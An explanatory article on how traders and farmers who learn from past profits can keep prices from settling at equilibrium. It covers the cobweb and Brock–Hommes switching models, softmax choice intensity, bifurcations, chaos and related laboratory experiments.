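# How adaptive agents that learn from rewards can keep market prices from settling into equilibrium

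## Equilibrium prices and traders who adapt to reward

Economists who model a market usually begin with its equilibrium, the state in which supply equals demand and nobody has a reason to act differently. Other models begin with traders or sellers who do not know the equilibrium. These agents try different actions and repeat the ones that have been profitable. Their choices move the price, which changes which actions are profitable. In some of these models the price settles at equilibrium, while in others it cycles, rises into bubbles and falls back, or fluctuates without ever repeating itself.

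Traders who learn from profit and loss may not bring prices to equilibrium, because the profit from a way of trading depends on the price, and the price depends on how everyone else is trading. A forecast that loses money among careful investors may earn well among people who share it. This weakens the argument that someone who keeps buying at too high a price will lose money and learn from it. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, recounts a stronger version of that argument, made by Milton Friedman in 1953, in which speculators with mistaken beliefs lose money to better-informed traders and drop out, so the price returns to what the asset is worth.

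### Equilibrium, fundamental value and rational expectations

Suppose that at a price of p, buyers want 120 − 2p units of a good and sellers offer p units. The equilibrium price is 40, where supply and demand are both 40 units. At that price no one wants to change what they do, given what they know, though a badly informed seller may be content with a choice that a better-informed one would regret.

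The price of an asset such as a share is usually judged against its fundamental value, which is the sum of its expected future payments, discounted to today. If a share pays an average of 3 a year forever and a safe investment earns 5% a year, the share's fundamental value is 3/1.05 + 3/1.05² + … = 3/0.05 = 60.

Rational expectations is an assumption about forecasts. If the good in the first example takes a season to produce, sellers must choose a quantity based on the price they expect. If they all expect 50, they bring 50 units to market, and buyers will take that many only at a price of 35. If they all expect 40, the price is 40. That is the only forecast that comes true, and it is the one that someone who knew the whole model would make. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that firms' expectations are essentially the predictions of the relevant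 economic theory. He did not suppose that firms do the theorist's algebra, or that their forecasts are perfect or all alike. He argued that if the theory predicted much better than the firms did, anyone who knew it could profit by speculating on inventories or selling forecasts until the firms' average forecast caught up. In his account, individual errors cancel out unless they are strongly correlated. This exception matters a lot in a market where many agents adopt whatever has just paid, because their errors may be correlated.

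Even correct forecasts are not quite enough to determine the price of a share. If the share worth 60 trades at 70, a buyer who wants a 5% return needs 3.50 over the year. Dividends provide 3, so the price must rise to 70.50 to provide the rest. If everyone expects 70.50 and that turns out to be the price, nobody has made a mistake, yet the gap above fundamental value has grown from 10 to 10.50. Economists call such a path a rational bubble, and they rule it out by adding the condition that the price cannot grow as fast as the interest rate forever. Hommes adds the more practical difficulty that when traders hold different beliefs, they need perfect knowledge of everyone else's beliefs to work out the rational-expectations price. He considers such knowledge virtually impossible in a real market.

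A model "settles" when the price stops moving, when each agent stops changing its rule, or when the shares of agents using each rule stay constant. These don't always happen together. The shares using two rules can stay at 60% and 40% while individual agents keep switching in both directions. The price can stay at equilibrium with several rules still in use, since a trader who expects no change and one who extrapolates the latest change make the same forecast when the price is constant. The price can also swing even if no agent changes its rule, because some rules produce swings by themselves.

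### From reward to choice

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial to take rewarded actions more often. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the basic loop, in which the agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a reward and updates how it chooses actions.

1. Each agent acts on its current behavioural mode, meaning one of the rules it can follow, such as betting on fundamental value, following the trend or staying out. All the orders together set the price.
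2. The price turns each position into a profit or a loss, which is the reward.
3. The agent updates its performance score, the running record of reward that it keeps for each mode.
4. It chooses a mode again, favouring those with better scores, and the new mix of modes sets the next price.

Agents choose based on past profits, and their choices then help set a price at which those profits may no longer be available.

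A common form of the score is

U(t) = reward(t) + w·U(t−1)

where w, between 0 and 1, is memory. With w = 0 only the latest reward counts, and with w = 1 the score is the sum of all rewards so far. In between, old rewards fade: at w = 0.9 a profit made ten periods ago has about a third of its original weight. Hommes also subtracts any cost of using the mode, for instance the cost of researching a company.

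To turn scores into choices, most of these models use

share of a mode = exp(βU) / sum of exp(βU) over all modes

where β is the intensity of choice. Take two modes with scores of 1.0 and 0.5. At β = 0 the agents split evenly whatever the scores. At β = 1 the calculation is 2.72/(2.72 + 1.65), so 62% take the better mode. At β = 10 it is 99%, and as β goes to infinity all of them do. Now let the two scores change places. At β = 1 the first mode drops from 62% to 38%, and most of the market carries on as before. At β = 10 it drops from 99% to 1%. Half a point of profit has sent nearly everyone to the other side, and the price has to absorb all of those orders at once.

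Memory can have a similar effect. A mode that earns 1 every period builds up a score of 1/(1 − w), which is 10 when w = 0.9, so a long memory enlarges lasting differences in reward as well as smoothing out brief ones. This probably partly explains Hommes's report that lengthening memory can destabilise an asset market in much the same way as raising β. In the Franke–Westerhoff stock-market model, however, as *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) presents it, the score is a weighted average, η times the old score plus (1 − η) times the new gain, so a longer memory slows changes in the score without enlarging it.

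The economists' choice rule is the softmax rule of reinforcement learning. Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook gives it in the section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, with a "temperature" equal to 1/β. The two fields justify the rule differently. Hommes derives it by supposing that each agent observes the scores with random noise, so a higher β means less noise and, in that sense, a more rational agent. In reinforcement learning, some randomness is useful because an agent that always takes the action with the best record never finds out whether another is better.

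A larger difference is what the agents can see. In Hommes's models, each agent can see the scores of all modes, including those it has not used. The learners in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) follow the same softmax rule, but each updates only the value of the action it has just taken, moving that value a fraction of the way towards the reward received. In *Agentic Markets*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) consider such limited information realistic for online sellers, who see the profit at the price they charged but not what they would have earned at other prices.

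Randomness can also make a population of learners settle somewhere other than the textbook equilibrium. If agents keep β fixed and their behaviour settles, it settles at a quantal response equilibrium, where the shares produce rewards whose softmax gives back the same shares. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that this is a Nash equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) of a different game, whose payoffs include a bonus for acting randomly.

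### A target that moves

Much of the theory of learning from reward assumes a stationary environment, where the same action in the same situation keeps bringing the same average reward. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that with several learners this assumption can fail because something outside the agents changes or because the other agents are learning at the same time.

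A dividend cut from 3 to 2, for example, would lower the share's fundamental value from 60 to 40. A trader's old scores would become misleading, but the new situation would then stay the same, so the trader could catch up. When other agents are learning, their changing behavior may not give the trader time to catch up. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but it stops being the best once the opponent learns, even though the rules haven't changed. Researchers call this the moving target problem, and it gets worse the less the agents know about one another's strategies. In a market, each trader who adapts to the others gives them a reason to adapt again.

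It is not obvious how much an agent should remember in such conditions. An agent with w near 1 keeps relying on past profits after the market has changed, while one with w near 0 discards useful experience and reacts to every chance fluctuation.

### Feedback and stability

Whether adaptation stabilizes or destabilizes the price depends heavily on how the price responds to forecasts. Under negative feedback, a higher expected price lowers the actual price. In the standard example, producers who expect a high price produce more, and the extra supply pushes the price down. Under positive feedback, a higher expected price raises the actual price, as when investors who expect a share to rise buy it now.

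Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared the two in the laboratory. Groups of six people forecast a price, and a formula turned their average forecast into the actual price:

positive feedback: price = 60 + (20/21)·(average forecast − 60)

negative feedback: price = 60 − (20/21)·(average forecast − 60)

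plus a little noise. The equilibrium is 60 in both, and only the sign differs. (The slope 20/21 is 1/1.05, which is how strongly next year's expected price bears on today's price in the share example above.) Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, describes the outcome. With negative feedback the price reached 60 and stayed there after about ten periods. With positive feedback people agreed with one another within two or three periods, but on a forecast of around 30, and the price then drifted slowly up and down around 60.

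The standard test of local stability gives some idea why. It measures the number by which a small deviation from the equilibrium price is multiplied each period. The deviation dies out if this multiplier is below 1 in size and grows if it is above 1. A negative multiplier means that the price jumps from one side of equilibrium to the other. If everyone in the experiment expects the last price to recur, the multiplier is 20/21 under positive feedback and −20/21 under negative feedback. By this test, the two markets are equally stable and return to equilibrium equally slowly. In both, a deviation of 10 shrinks in size to about 9.5, 9.1 and 8.6 over three periods, with alternating signs under negative feedback.

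But if people move their forecast only halfway from the old forecast towards the latest price, the multiplier under negative feedback becomes ½ − ½·(20/21), or about 0.02, and the deviation disappears almost at once. Under positive feedback the multiplier is about 0.98, so the deviation fades slowly. If everyone's forecast is 10 above equilibrium, each person misses the actual price by nearly 20 under negative feedback and by less than half a point under positive feedback. A reward for accuracy therefore hardly penalises a shared mistake under positive feedback, which leaves people little to learn from.

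The multiplier thus depends on both the market and the agents' rules, so a calculation that assumes the wrong rules can mislead. In *Adaptive Behavior in the Lab*, Hennequin, Hommes and colleagues (2025) had groups of six forecast the prices of two goods over fifty rounds, telling them only the direction of each feedback. Most theories of learning imply that such a market converges whenever the leading multiplier from forecasts to prices is below 1 in size. The market did converge when the multiplier was 0.7, with prices on average about 5% away from equilibrium from round eleven on. At 0.95, with positive feedback throughout, the average distance was more than twice the equilibrium price. People had begun to extrapolate trends, which added an instability that the 0.95 does not include.

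β affects the multiplier because it affects how many agents use each rule near equilibrium. As β rises, the multiplier may pass 1 in size, causing a bifurcation, which is a change in the kind of motion, for instance from rest to a cycle between a high and a low price. The multiplier covers only small deviations, so it can't be used to predict how far the price will then move. The swings often stay bounded because large losses drive agents to another rule. Hommes finds such bifurcations both among farmers who choose between a free forecast and a costly one and among stock traders who switch between fundamental value and trend. In both cases, the population is less stable when it is more "rational", in the sense of having a higher β.

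Further bifurcations can lead to chaos, motion that follows fixed rules but never repeats and magnifies tiny differences in the starting point. If the gap between two runs of the same market doubles each period, a price difference of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten periods. This can happen without any outside shock, and forecasts that are good for a few periods can be useless twenty periods ahead. Bichler and colleagues note that learning in games can produce convergence, cycles or chaos, and that the existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that learners will reach it. Even very small games can be chaotic. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), two learners play a version of Matching Pennies with two states. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, and these roles swap between the states. Without exploration,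 their play can become chaotic. With some exploration (a lower β), the oscillations shrink until both players show each side of the coin half the time.

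## Farmers who choose between a free forecast and a costly one

Accurate forecasts can hold a market at its equilibrium price, but once the price is there, farmers have little reason to pay for them. Brock and Hommes (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, showed that this alone can make prices chaotic. They used the cobweb model, which economists have long applied to farm goods such as pigs and corn. The good takes one season to produce and cannot be stored, so farmers must choose their output before they know the price. If they expect a high price, they produce more, which lowers the actual price. Because of this negative feedback, high and low prices alternate if farmers expect the last price to recur.

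In Hommes and Brock's model, each farmer can avoid this mistake by buying a perfect forecast. Farmers buy it when prices swing widely, which steadies prices. The forecast is then no longer worth its cost, so they stop buying it and the swings return.

### The price and the value of a forecast

Suppose buyers demand a − d·p units at price p, and farmers who expect price q produce s·q units. The slopes d and s measure how strongly each side responds to the price. The supply rule maximises a farmer's profit if producing y units costs y²/(2s). Demand equals supply at the equilibrium price p* = a/(d + s).

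Each season a farmer can use the last price as a forecast, which is free, or pay C for a forecast that will turn out to be exactly right. Economists call the free forecast naive. If a share n of the farmers buys the perfect forecast, the market clears when

a − d·p(t) = n·s·p(t) + (1 − n)·s·p(t−1)

The left side is demand. On the right are the output of the farmers who foresaw today's price and the output of those who planned for yesterday's. Solving for p(t), and writing x for the deviation of the price from p*, gives

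x(t) = −[(1 − n)·s / (d + n·s)]·x(t−1)

The bracket shrinks as more farmers buy the forecast, because a farmer who foresees a low price produces less, which keeps the price from falling as far. If every farmer buys it, the bracket is zero and the price goes straight to equilibrium.

The results do not seem to depend on the forecast being perfect. Hommes reports similar behaviour when farmers choose between expecting the price to return to p* and using adaptive expectations, in which a farmer moves the old forecast part of the way towards the latest price.

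To find out when the forecast is worth buying, compare the profits. A farmer who foresaw p(t) earns (s/2)·p(t)² before paying for the forecast. A farmer who planned for p(t−1) earns (s/2)·p(t−1)·(2p(t) − p(t−1)). The difference between them is a perfect square, so

advantage of buying = (s/2)·(price change)² − C

Halving the price change cuts the loss from a naive forecast to a quarter of its previous size. The loss is therefore tiny near equilibrium, while C stays the same.

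Farmers choose between the forecasts by the softmax rule, with intensity of choice β. The performance score is last season's profit, minus the forecast's cost C for farmers who paid for it.

### How the equilibrium loses its stability

At the equilibrium price both forecasts are correct, so a farmer who buys the costly one wastes its cost C. Under the softmax rule, a share n = 1/(1 + exp(βC)) of farmers still buys it. Substituting this share into the bracket above gives the multiplier at equilibrium. Small deviations from the equilibrium price hardly change the share, because the advantage of buying depends on the square of the price change.

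Take the example that Hommes uses, with d = 0.5, s = 1.35 and C = 1. If all farmers were naive, the multiplier would be −1.35/0.5 = −2.7, and any deviation would nearly triple each season while changing sign. At β = 0, half of the farmers buy the forecast regardless of profit, and the multiplier is only about −0.57. As β rises, fewer of them waste their money and the multiplier grows in size. It reaches −1 when the naive share exceeds the buying share by d/s, which happens at

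β = (2/C)·artanh(d/s)

where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. In the example this is about 0.78, and 31% of farmers are still buying. Just beyond that value the price begins to alternate between two levels, a bifurcation that mathematicians call period doubling. At β = 1 the price is 0.29 above equilibrium in one season and 0.29 below it in the next.

So the market is stable at low β only because nearly a third or more of the farmers pay for a forecast that is no better than the free one. This is arguably an odd feature of the softmax rule. Branch and McGough (2006), in *Replicator dynamics in a Cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, replaced it with a replicator rule from evolutionary game theory, under which the less profitable forecast loses a percentage of its users each season. At equilibrium the costly forecast eventually loses all of them. This makes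 the market less stable than under the softmax rule, because the multiplier is then the full −s/d, and if s is greater than d the equilibrium is unstable however slowly farmers adapt. In simulations with s twice as large as d, they found a cycle of 18 periods, then one of 36 when farmers adapted slightly faster, and then what looks like chaos.

### Away from equilibrium

The size of the price movements is easiest to work out with infinite β, where all farmers choose whichever forecast has just earned more. In the example, they switch to the costly forecast when the price has changed by more than √(2C/s), or about 1.22.

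If the price starts 0.1 above equilibrium and all farmers are naive, its deviation becomes −0.27, then 0.73, then −1.97. The change from −0.27 to 0.73 is about 1.00, not quite enough to justify buying the costly forecast. The change from 0.73 to −1.97 is 2.70, so everyone buys it, and the next price is p*. One season later the price has stopped changing and everyone goes back to the free forecast. The price stays at p* because −2.7 times zero is zero. With infinite β, the market always ends up at an unstable equilibrium.

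A small shock to demand is enough to upset this. If the shock leaves the price 0.1 from equilibrium, the farmers start buying the costly forecast again after three seasons. They start after five seasons if the gap is 0.01, and after seven if it is 0.001. Small random shocks every season therefore make the price alternate irregularly between quiet spells and bursts much larger than the shocks.

A high but finite β has the same effect without any shocks, because a few farmers keep using the free forecast when nearly everyone else has switched, which prevents the price from reaching p* exactly. The table shows the example from the same starting point, with β infinite and with β = 5.

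| Season | Deviation, β infinite | Deviation, β = 5 | Share buying for next season, β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 1 | −0.27 | −0.26 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 12% |
| 3 | −1.97 | −1.22 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0007 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | −0.0004 | 1% |
| 11 | 0 | −0.12 | 1% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.33 | 1% |
| 13 | 0 | −0.84 | 40% |
| 14 | 0 | 0.66 | 93% |
| 15 | 0 | −0.04 | 3% |

After the burst in season 3, the price lands within 0.0007 of equilibrium, and the deviation takes eight seasons to grow past 0.13. The next burst is milder and the farmers do not all switch at once, so the price returns only to within 0.04 of equilibrium and is 0.23 away two seasons later. How long a quiet spell lasts depends on how close to equilibrium the last burst left the price, which depends on the details of that burst. A tiny difference in the starting price can therefore put two runs of the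 same market in different phases later on.

In Hommes's simulations of this example, the price is steady at low β. As β rises, the price starts to cycle between two values, then goes through further bifurcations and becomes chaotic, as it is at β = 5. Hommes and Brock also proved more generally that if s is greater than d and C is positive, the market has strange attractors for a set of β values with positive total length. A strange attractor is an intricately shaped set of states towards which the market moves and on which its motion is chaotic. Chaos therefore occurs at more than a few isolated values of β, though not necessarily at every high value. The proof relies on paths that leave the area near the equilibrium and later return to it, as in the table.

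### The cost of the forecast

The result fails if s is less than d. The price then converges for every β, because even when all farmers are naive, each deviation from equilibrium is only s/d times as large as the last.

The market is also stable if the perfect forecast is free (C = 0). The perfect forecast then never earns less than the naive one, so at least half of the farmers always use it. In the example, this keeps the multiplier from exceeding 0.57 in size, so the price converges for every β. If farmers have to pay anything for the forecast, however little, the market is unstable when β is high enough.

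A very small forecast cost can still cause chaos, but the price swings are then very small too. Stability depends on the product βC, so cutting the cost C to a tenth raises the critical β tenfold, from about 0.78 to 7.8. A lower cost also makes the swings smaller, because farmers start buying the forecast after a smaller price change. If C falls to a hundredth of its old value and β rises a hundredfold, the price follows the same pattern with swings one tenth as large.

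Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2018) varied the cost in an experiment with people, reported in *A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model*. Participants repeatedly chose between a costly option that stabilised a price-like number and a cheap option that destabilised it, and their payoffs depended on how far the number was from zero. The number stayed stable when the cost was low. When the cost was high, it went through the expected booms and crashes at first. These faded over time, but the number remained more volatile than in the low-cost groups. The researchers' estimates of β from participants' choices were much lower in the high-cost groups, so people apparently became less sensitive to differences in payoff when conditions were unstable. Hommes and Brock treat β as a fixed property of the farmers. If it instead falls when prices swing, lasting chaos is less likely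 than their model implies.

### Farmers who look ahead

The farmers in the model can have perfect foresight about the price, yet they choose their forecasts based on last season's profits. This inconsistency may cause the instability, so Brock, Dindo and Hommes (2006), in *Adaptive rational equilibrium with forward looking agents*, had farmers instead compare the profits that the two forecasts would bring in the coming season.

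This raises a problem, since farmers who knew their future profits could work out the future price without buying a forecast. Brock and colleagues avoid the problem by imagining an expert manager who offers to run the farm for a guaranteed net profit without revealing the fee. They present this as a theoretical benchmark and do not claim it is realistic.

When farmers look ahead, the equilibrium becomes unstable at the same β as when they look back, because at p* the forecast is still not worth its cost. But above that β, the price settles into a regular two-season cycle instead of becoming chaotic, no matter how high β is. The swings are also smaller. In the running example with infinite β, the highest and lowest possible prices are about 4.8 apart when farmers look back and about 1.8 apart when they look ahead. Farmers who see a large error coming gradually start buying the forecast before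 it happens. The drawback is that the price never returns close to equilibrium, because only a large burst would bring it back.

In a less demanding version, the naive farmers estimate their future profit by assuming that the current price will last. A high price then makes them too optimistic, so they keep using the free forecast for too long. Chaos returns at high β, but the swings are about as small as those with perfectly forward-looking farmers. Together, these results suggest that mistakes about profit cause the chaos, while the cost of the forecast makes the equilibrium unstable.

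The price can cycle even when all farmers are alike. Brock and colleagues also consider a single representative farmer who chooses how accurate a forecast to buy, at a cost that rises increasingly fast with accuracy. When s is greater than d, this farmer never finds it worthwhile to buy perfect accuracy permanently, and the price again ends in a two-season cycle.

### Other rules and other ways of learning

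A price that alternates between two levels should be easy to predict without paying an expert. Brock and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with s five times as large as d by adding a rule that predicts the same price as two seasons earlier. When the new rule had a cost, but one lower than C, it largely replaced the perfect forecast, and the two-season cycle continued with smaller swings. When it was free, the market moved to a three-season cycle. They then added free rules that look back three, four and five seasons. The first two lengthened the cycle to four and then five seasons, and with the last the price settled at equilibrium. With so many rules in use, the farmers as a group behave as if they were forecasting an average of past prices, so one high price has little effect on their output.

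*Rational Routes to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1995) gives a general condition: cycles and chaos can arise when at least one available forecast pulls the price towards equilibrium and at least one pushes it away. The stabilising forecast must also be the expensive one. This is probably the model's most serious limitation, because remembering a few old prices costs very little.

Arifovic (1994), in *Genetic algorithm learning and the cobweb model*, gave firms no forecasting rules. A string of thirty zeros and ones represents each firm's output. After each period, firms copy one another's strings, favoring the more profitable ones, and the algorithm swaps parts of strings and flips a few digits at random. In this basic version, the price kept fluctuating in every simulation. Arifovic then added a test called election, in which a new string replaces an old one only if it would have earned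 more at the last price. With election, firms reached the equilibrium output in every simulation, even in a market that would be unstable under naive forecasts.

Election works because it stops the random changes once the price reaches equilibrium. At that price every other output earns less than the current one, so no new string passes the test. If demand then shifts, some new strings pass and the search starts again. The firms need only the last price and their own costs and profits, and never have to work out which output maximises profit.

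This contradicts Hommes and Brock less directly than it may seem. Only one of Arifovic's seven sets of parameters is unstable under naive forecasts, and only slightly, with a multiplier of −1.05 compared with −2.7 in the farmers' example. The firms also pay nothing to test an idea, so they have no incentive to economise on information.

Hommes and Lux (2008), in *Individual Expectations and Aggregate Behavior in Learning to Forecast Experiments*, applied genetic algorithms to a much less stable cobweb market, with a multiplier at equilibrium of about −7.7 and a curved supply function that keeps the price within bounds. Six simulated forecasters each had ten rules, which combined an average price level with a response to the latest deviation from it. These algorithms also used election. The average price was close to equilibrium, but the price kept fluctuating, with a variance between 1.5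 and 2.0, compared with the 0.25 that outside shocks alone would have produced.

Hommes and Lux also tried reinforcement learners, which picked from a fixed set of such rules according to past payoffs. Prices never converged and kept moving in visible cycles, even in a market where they would have converged with naive forecasters. Giving each learner 5,000 rules instead of 50 made no difference. Prices probably failed to converge because the learners chose rules in proportion to payoff, which kept mediocre rules in use. This result does not hold for all reinforcement learners. In the cobweb market of *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), standard reinforcement learners rewarded for accurate forecasts produced prices that varied far less than those in experiments with people.

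## Stock traders who switch between fundamental value and trend

In *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, Brock and Hommes (1998) moved their switching model from farm goods to shares, where higher expected prices push prices up. Some traders are fundamentalists, who expect the price to return to fundamental value, and others are trend followers, who expect the gap between price and value to widen. All traders know the fundamental value and disagree only about how far the price will stray from it. Even so, once they respond strongly to recent profits, the price can settle away from fundamental value, cycle, or go through irregular bubbles and crashes.

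### How forecasts set the price

Each trader divides money between a share and a safe investment that turns 1 into R after one period. The share's excess return is what it pays beyond the safe investment, p(t+1) + dividend − R·p(t). A trader who dislikes risk holds

number of shares = expected excess return / (aσ²)

where a measures the dislike of risk and σ² is the variance that everyone expects the return to have. The examples below set aσ² to 1. A negative number means a short position, in which the trader sells borrowed shares and gains if the price falls.

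The model has no outside supply of shares, so all the holdings add up to zero. The expected excess returns, weighted by the share n of traders of each type, must then add up to zero as well:

R·p(t) = sum over types of n·(expected price + expected dividend)

The traders agree about dividends. If they all expected the fundamental value p*, the same equation would read R·p* = p* + dividend. Subtracting it, and writing x for the deviation of the price from p*, gives

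R·x(t) = sum over types of n·f

where f is a type's forecast of x(t+1). Traders make this forecast before they see today's price, so the latest deviation they can use is x(t−1). With R = 1.1, if everyone expects the price to be 11 above fundamental value next period, it is 10 above today. If only half of them expect this and the rest expect no deviation, it is 5 above.

A type's performance score is the profit it has made:

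U(t) = [x(t) − R·x(t−1)]·[f(t−1) − R·x(t−1)] − C + w·U(t−1)

The first bracket is the share's realized excess return, leaving aside surprises in the dividend. The second is the number of shares the type held. C is the cost of using the rule, and w is memory. Traders choose among rules by softmax with intensity of choice β. Brock and Hommes mostly set w to zero, so only the latest profit counts.

### Costly research against trend following

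In the simplest case, fundamentalists forecast a deviation of zero and pay C = 1 each period for research. Trend followers pay nothing and forecast g·x(t−1), with g = 1.2. If a share n of the traders follow the trend, then

x(t) = (n·g/R)·x(t−1)

With R = 1.1, a deviation from fundamental value grows if n is above R/g, which is 11/12. At fundamental value nobody makes a trading profit, so the two scores differ only by the cost of research, and the softmax rule gives n = 1/(1 + exp(−β)). Here n reaches 11/12 when β = ln 11, or about 2.40 (Hommes reads about 2.37 from a diagram). For lower β, the price returns to fundamental value.

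Just above the threshold, the price still comes to rest, but at one of two levels, one above fundamental value and one below. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation. For the price to stay constant away from fundamental value, exactly 11/12 of the traders must follow the trend, which requires

x² = (1 − ln 11/β) / 0.12

At β = 3 the price settles 1.29 above or below fundamental value, depending on where it starts. When it settles above, the share is overpriced and its price does not rise, so each trend follower, who owns 0.13 shares, loses about 0.02 a period. Each fundamentalist has sold 1.42 shares short and earns 0.18, but pays 1 for research. The fundamentalists therefore score lower than the trend followers, even though they are right that the share is overpriced.

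At β of about 3.33, these two resting prices also become unstable, and the price starts to cycle around one of them. Hommes calls this a Hopf bifurcation, the usual term for the appearance of a smooth cycle. The table follows a bubble at β = 3.6, starting when the deviation has reached 1 and is growing by about 6% a period. The last column compares the two groups' latest observed trading profits before the cost of research, so fundamentalists score better only when it exceeds 1.

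| Periods from peak | Deviation | Share of trend followers | Fundamentalists' lead in trading profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 1.66 | 96% | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1.88 | 92% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 90% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 85% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 75% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 45% | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 6% | 1.76 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 33% | 1.20 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 97% | 0.03 |

The bubble slows down because the profit from short positions grows with the size of the deviation, which gradually draws traders away from the trend. Once the trend followers' share drops below 11/12, the price falls. The fall makes short positions far more profitable, so more traders switch and the price falls faster. When the price is back near fundamental value, traders have nothing left to gain from research, so nearly everyone follows the trend again. The remaining deviation of 0.02 then takes about 70 periods to grow back to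 1.

Hommes describes the motion at β = 3.6 as chaotic. Hommes and Wagener (2008), in *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance*, use the same parameters and call it quasi-periodic, meaning it never repeats exactly but does not magnify small differences. Both report chaos at high β. With small random shocks added, the price also jumps between bubbles above fundamental value and slumps below it.

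These results hold only for some values of g, the strength of trend following. If g is less than R, the price always returns to fundamental value. If g is greater than 2R, trend followers make deviations grow even when they are only half the market, so the price leaves fundamental value even at β = 0. If g is greater than R², which is 1.21 here, prices may diverge to infinity. A rational bubble also grows by a factor of R² over the two periods between x(t−1) and x(t+1), so trend followers with g = 1.2 are forecasting nearly a rational bubble.

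### Markets where research is free

The cost of research also caused the instability among the farmers, but a stock market can be unstable without that cost. In Brock and Hommes's second case, fundamentalists pay nothing for research and share the market with optimists, who always expect the price to be 0.2 above fundamental value, and pessimists, who always expect it to be 0.2 below.

Near fundamental value, the softmax rule shifts traders towards optimism if the share has just paid more than the safe investment, and towards pessimism if it has paid less. For small deviations this gives

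R·x(t) = βV·[x(t−1) − R·x(t−2)]

where V is the variance of the three biases, (0 + 0.04 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.027. Swings grow once βV is above 1, so cycles begin at β = 37.5, close to the 37.4 that Hommes reads from a diagram.

As β goes to infinity, the price approaches a cycle of four periods. When everyone is an optimist, the price is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, above fundamental value. After a second period at this price, the share has paid less than the safe investment, so pessimists have the highest latest profit and everyone becomes a pessimist. The price then drops to 0.18 below fundamental value and stays there for two periods, until the share has paid more than the safe investment and everyone becomes an optimist again. These cycles are fairly regular, and Hommes finds no chaos in this case.

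Combining biases with trends produces chaos. Brock and Hommes's third case has R = 1.01 and four free rules:

| Type | Trend g | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamentalists | 0 | 0 |
| Optimistic trend followers | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Pessimistic trend followers | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Pure trend followers | 1.01 | 0 |

The biases now have a variance of 0.02, and cycles begin at β = 50, again where βV reaches 1. At β = 90.5 the motion is chaotic. The price stays near fundamental value for a while, then climbs in an optimistic phase and suddenly drops. To test how predictable the returns are, Hommes used a method that finds past patterns like the latest one and averages what followed them. The method forecast the chaotic returns well when there was no noise, but its accuracy deteriorated quickly when the price also contained random shocks. A trader in such a market could not easily tell when a bubble would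 end.

Hommes and Wagener also describe a market with a very large number of trader types, whose biases come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Like the markets with three or four rules, it becomes unstable when β times the variance of the biases reaches 1, so the instability does not depend on having few rules. More varied opinions make such a market less stable because traders have more extreme forecasts to adopt after a lucky period. Greater risk aversion makes it more stable because each trader takes smaller positions.

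### Longer memory

In *Rational Animal Spirits*, Brock and Hommes tested whether traders who remember more than the latest profit would recognize a temporary bubble. They used the market with costly research and kept β at 1, where the price returns to fundamental value if traders consider only the latest profit.

With memory w, a cost of 1 per period builds up in the fundamentalists' score to 1/(1 − w). The share of trend followers at fundamental value therefore passes 11/12 when 1/(1 − w) reaches ln 11, at w of about 0.58. As w rose further, the simulations went through the same stages as with a rising β. At w = 0.72 the price cycled around a level away from fundamental value, and at w = 0.75 the cycle was larger. At w of 0.95 or more, the price ended at fundamental value if nothing disturbed it, but this steady state was unstable. With random shocks, new bubbles began and each group tended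 to dominate for longer.

Brock and Hommes also report a case where memory stabilises the market. If traders subtract a penalty for risk from their profits, all the rules are free and scores never fade, every price path that stays within bounds returns to fundamental value. Hommes and Wagener point out that a score with such a penalty ranks rules by their squared forecast errors. Without the penalty, a rule can score well because its users took a large gamble that happened to make money.

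Looking further back at past prices and profits can either stabilise or destabilise a market. He and Li (2011), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and adaptive behaviour in a continuous-time asset price model*, modelled continuous trading with trend followers who compare the price with a moving average. They again found that a higher β can destabilise the market. A longer window of past prices and profits could also destabilise it, but lengthening the window further could make it stable again.

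### Friedman's argument

Milton Friedman argued that speculators can push a price away from fundamental value only by buying when it is high and selling when it is low, so they lose money and drop out. If he is right, none of these bubbles should last. His argument holds only if destabilising trades lose money and traders who lose money also lose their influence on the price.

In the market with costly research, Friedman is right that fundamentalists do better at trading than trend followers. Holding the share is profitable only if the price's deviation from fundamental value grows by more than 10% in a period. Even if everyone follows the trend, the deviation grows by a factor of only 1.2/1.1, or about 9%. Without random shocks, trend followers therefore never make a trading profit, even while the bubble is growing, and fundamentalists never make a trading loss. But over the whole bubble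 and crash at β = 3.6, fundamentalists earn on average only about 0.1 more per period from trading than trend followers do. Research costs them about ten times that, so trend followers survive.

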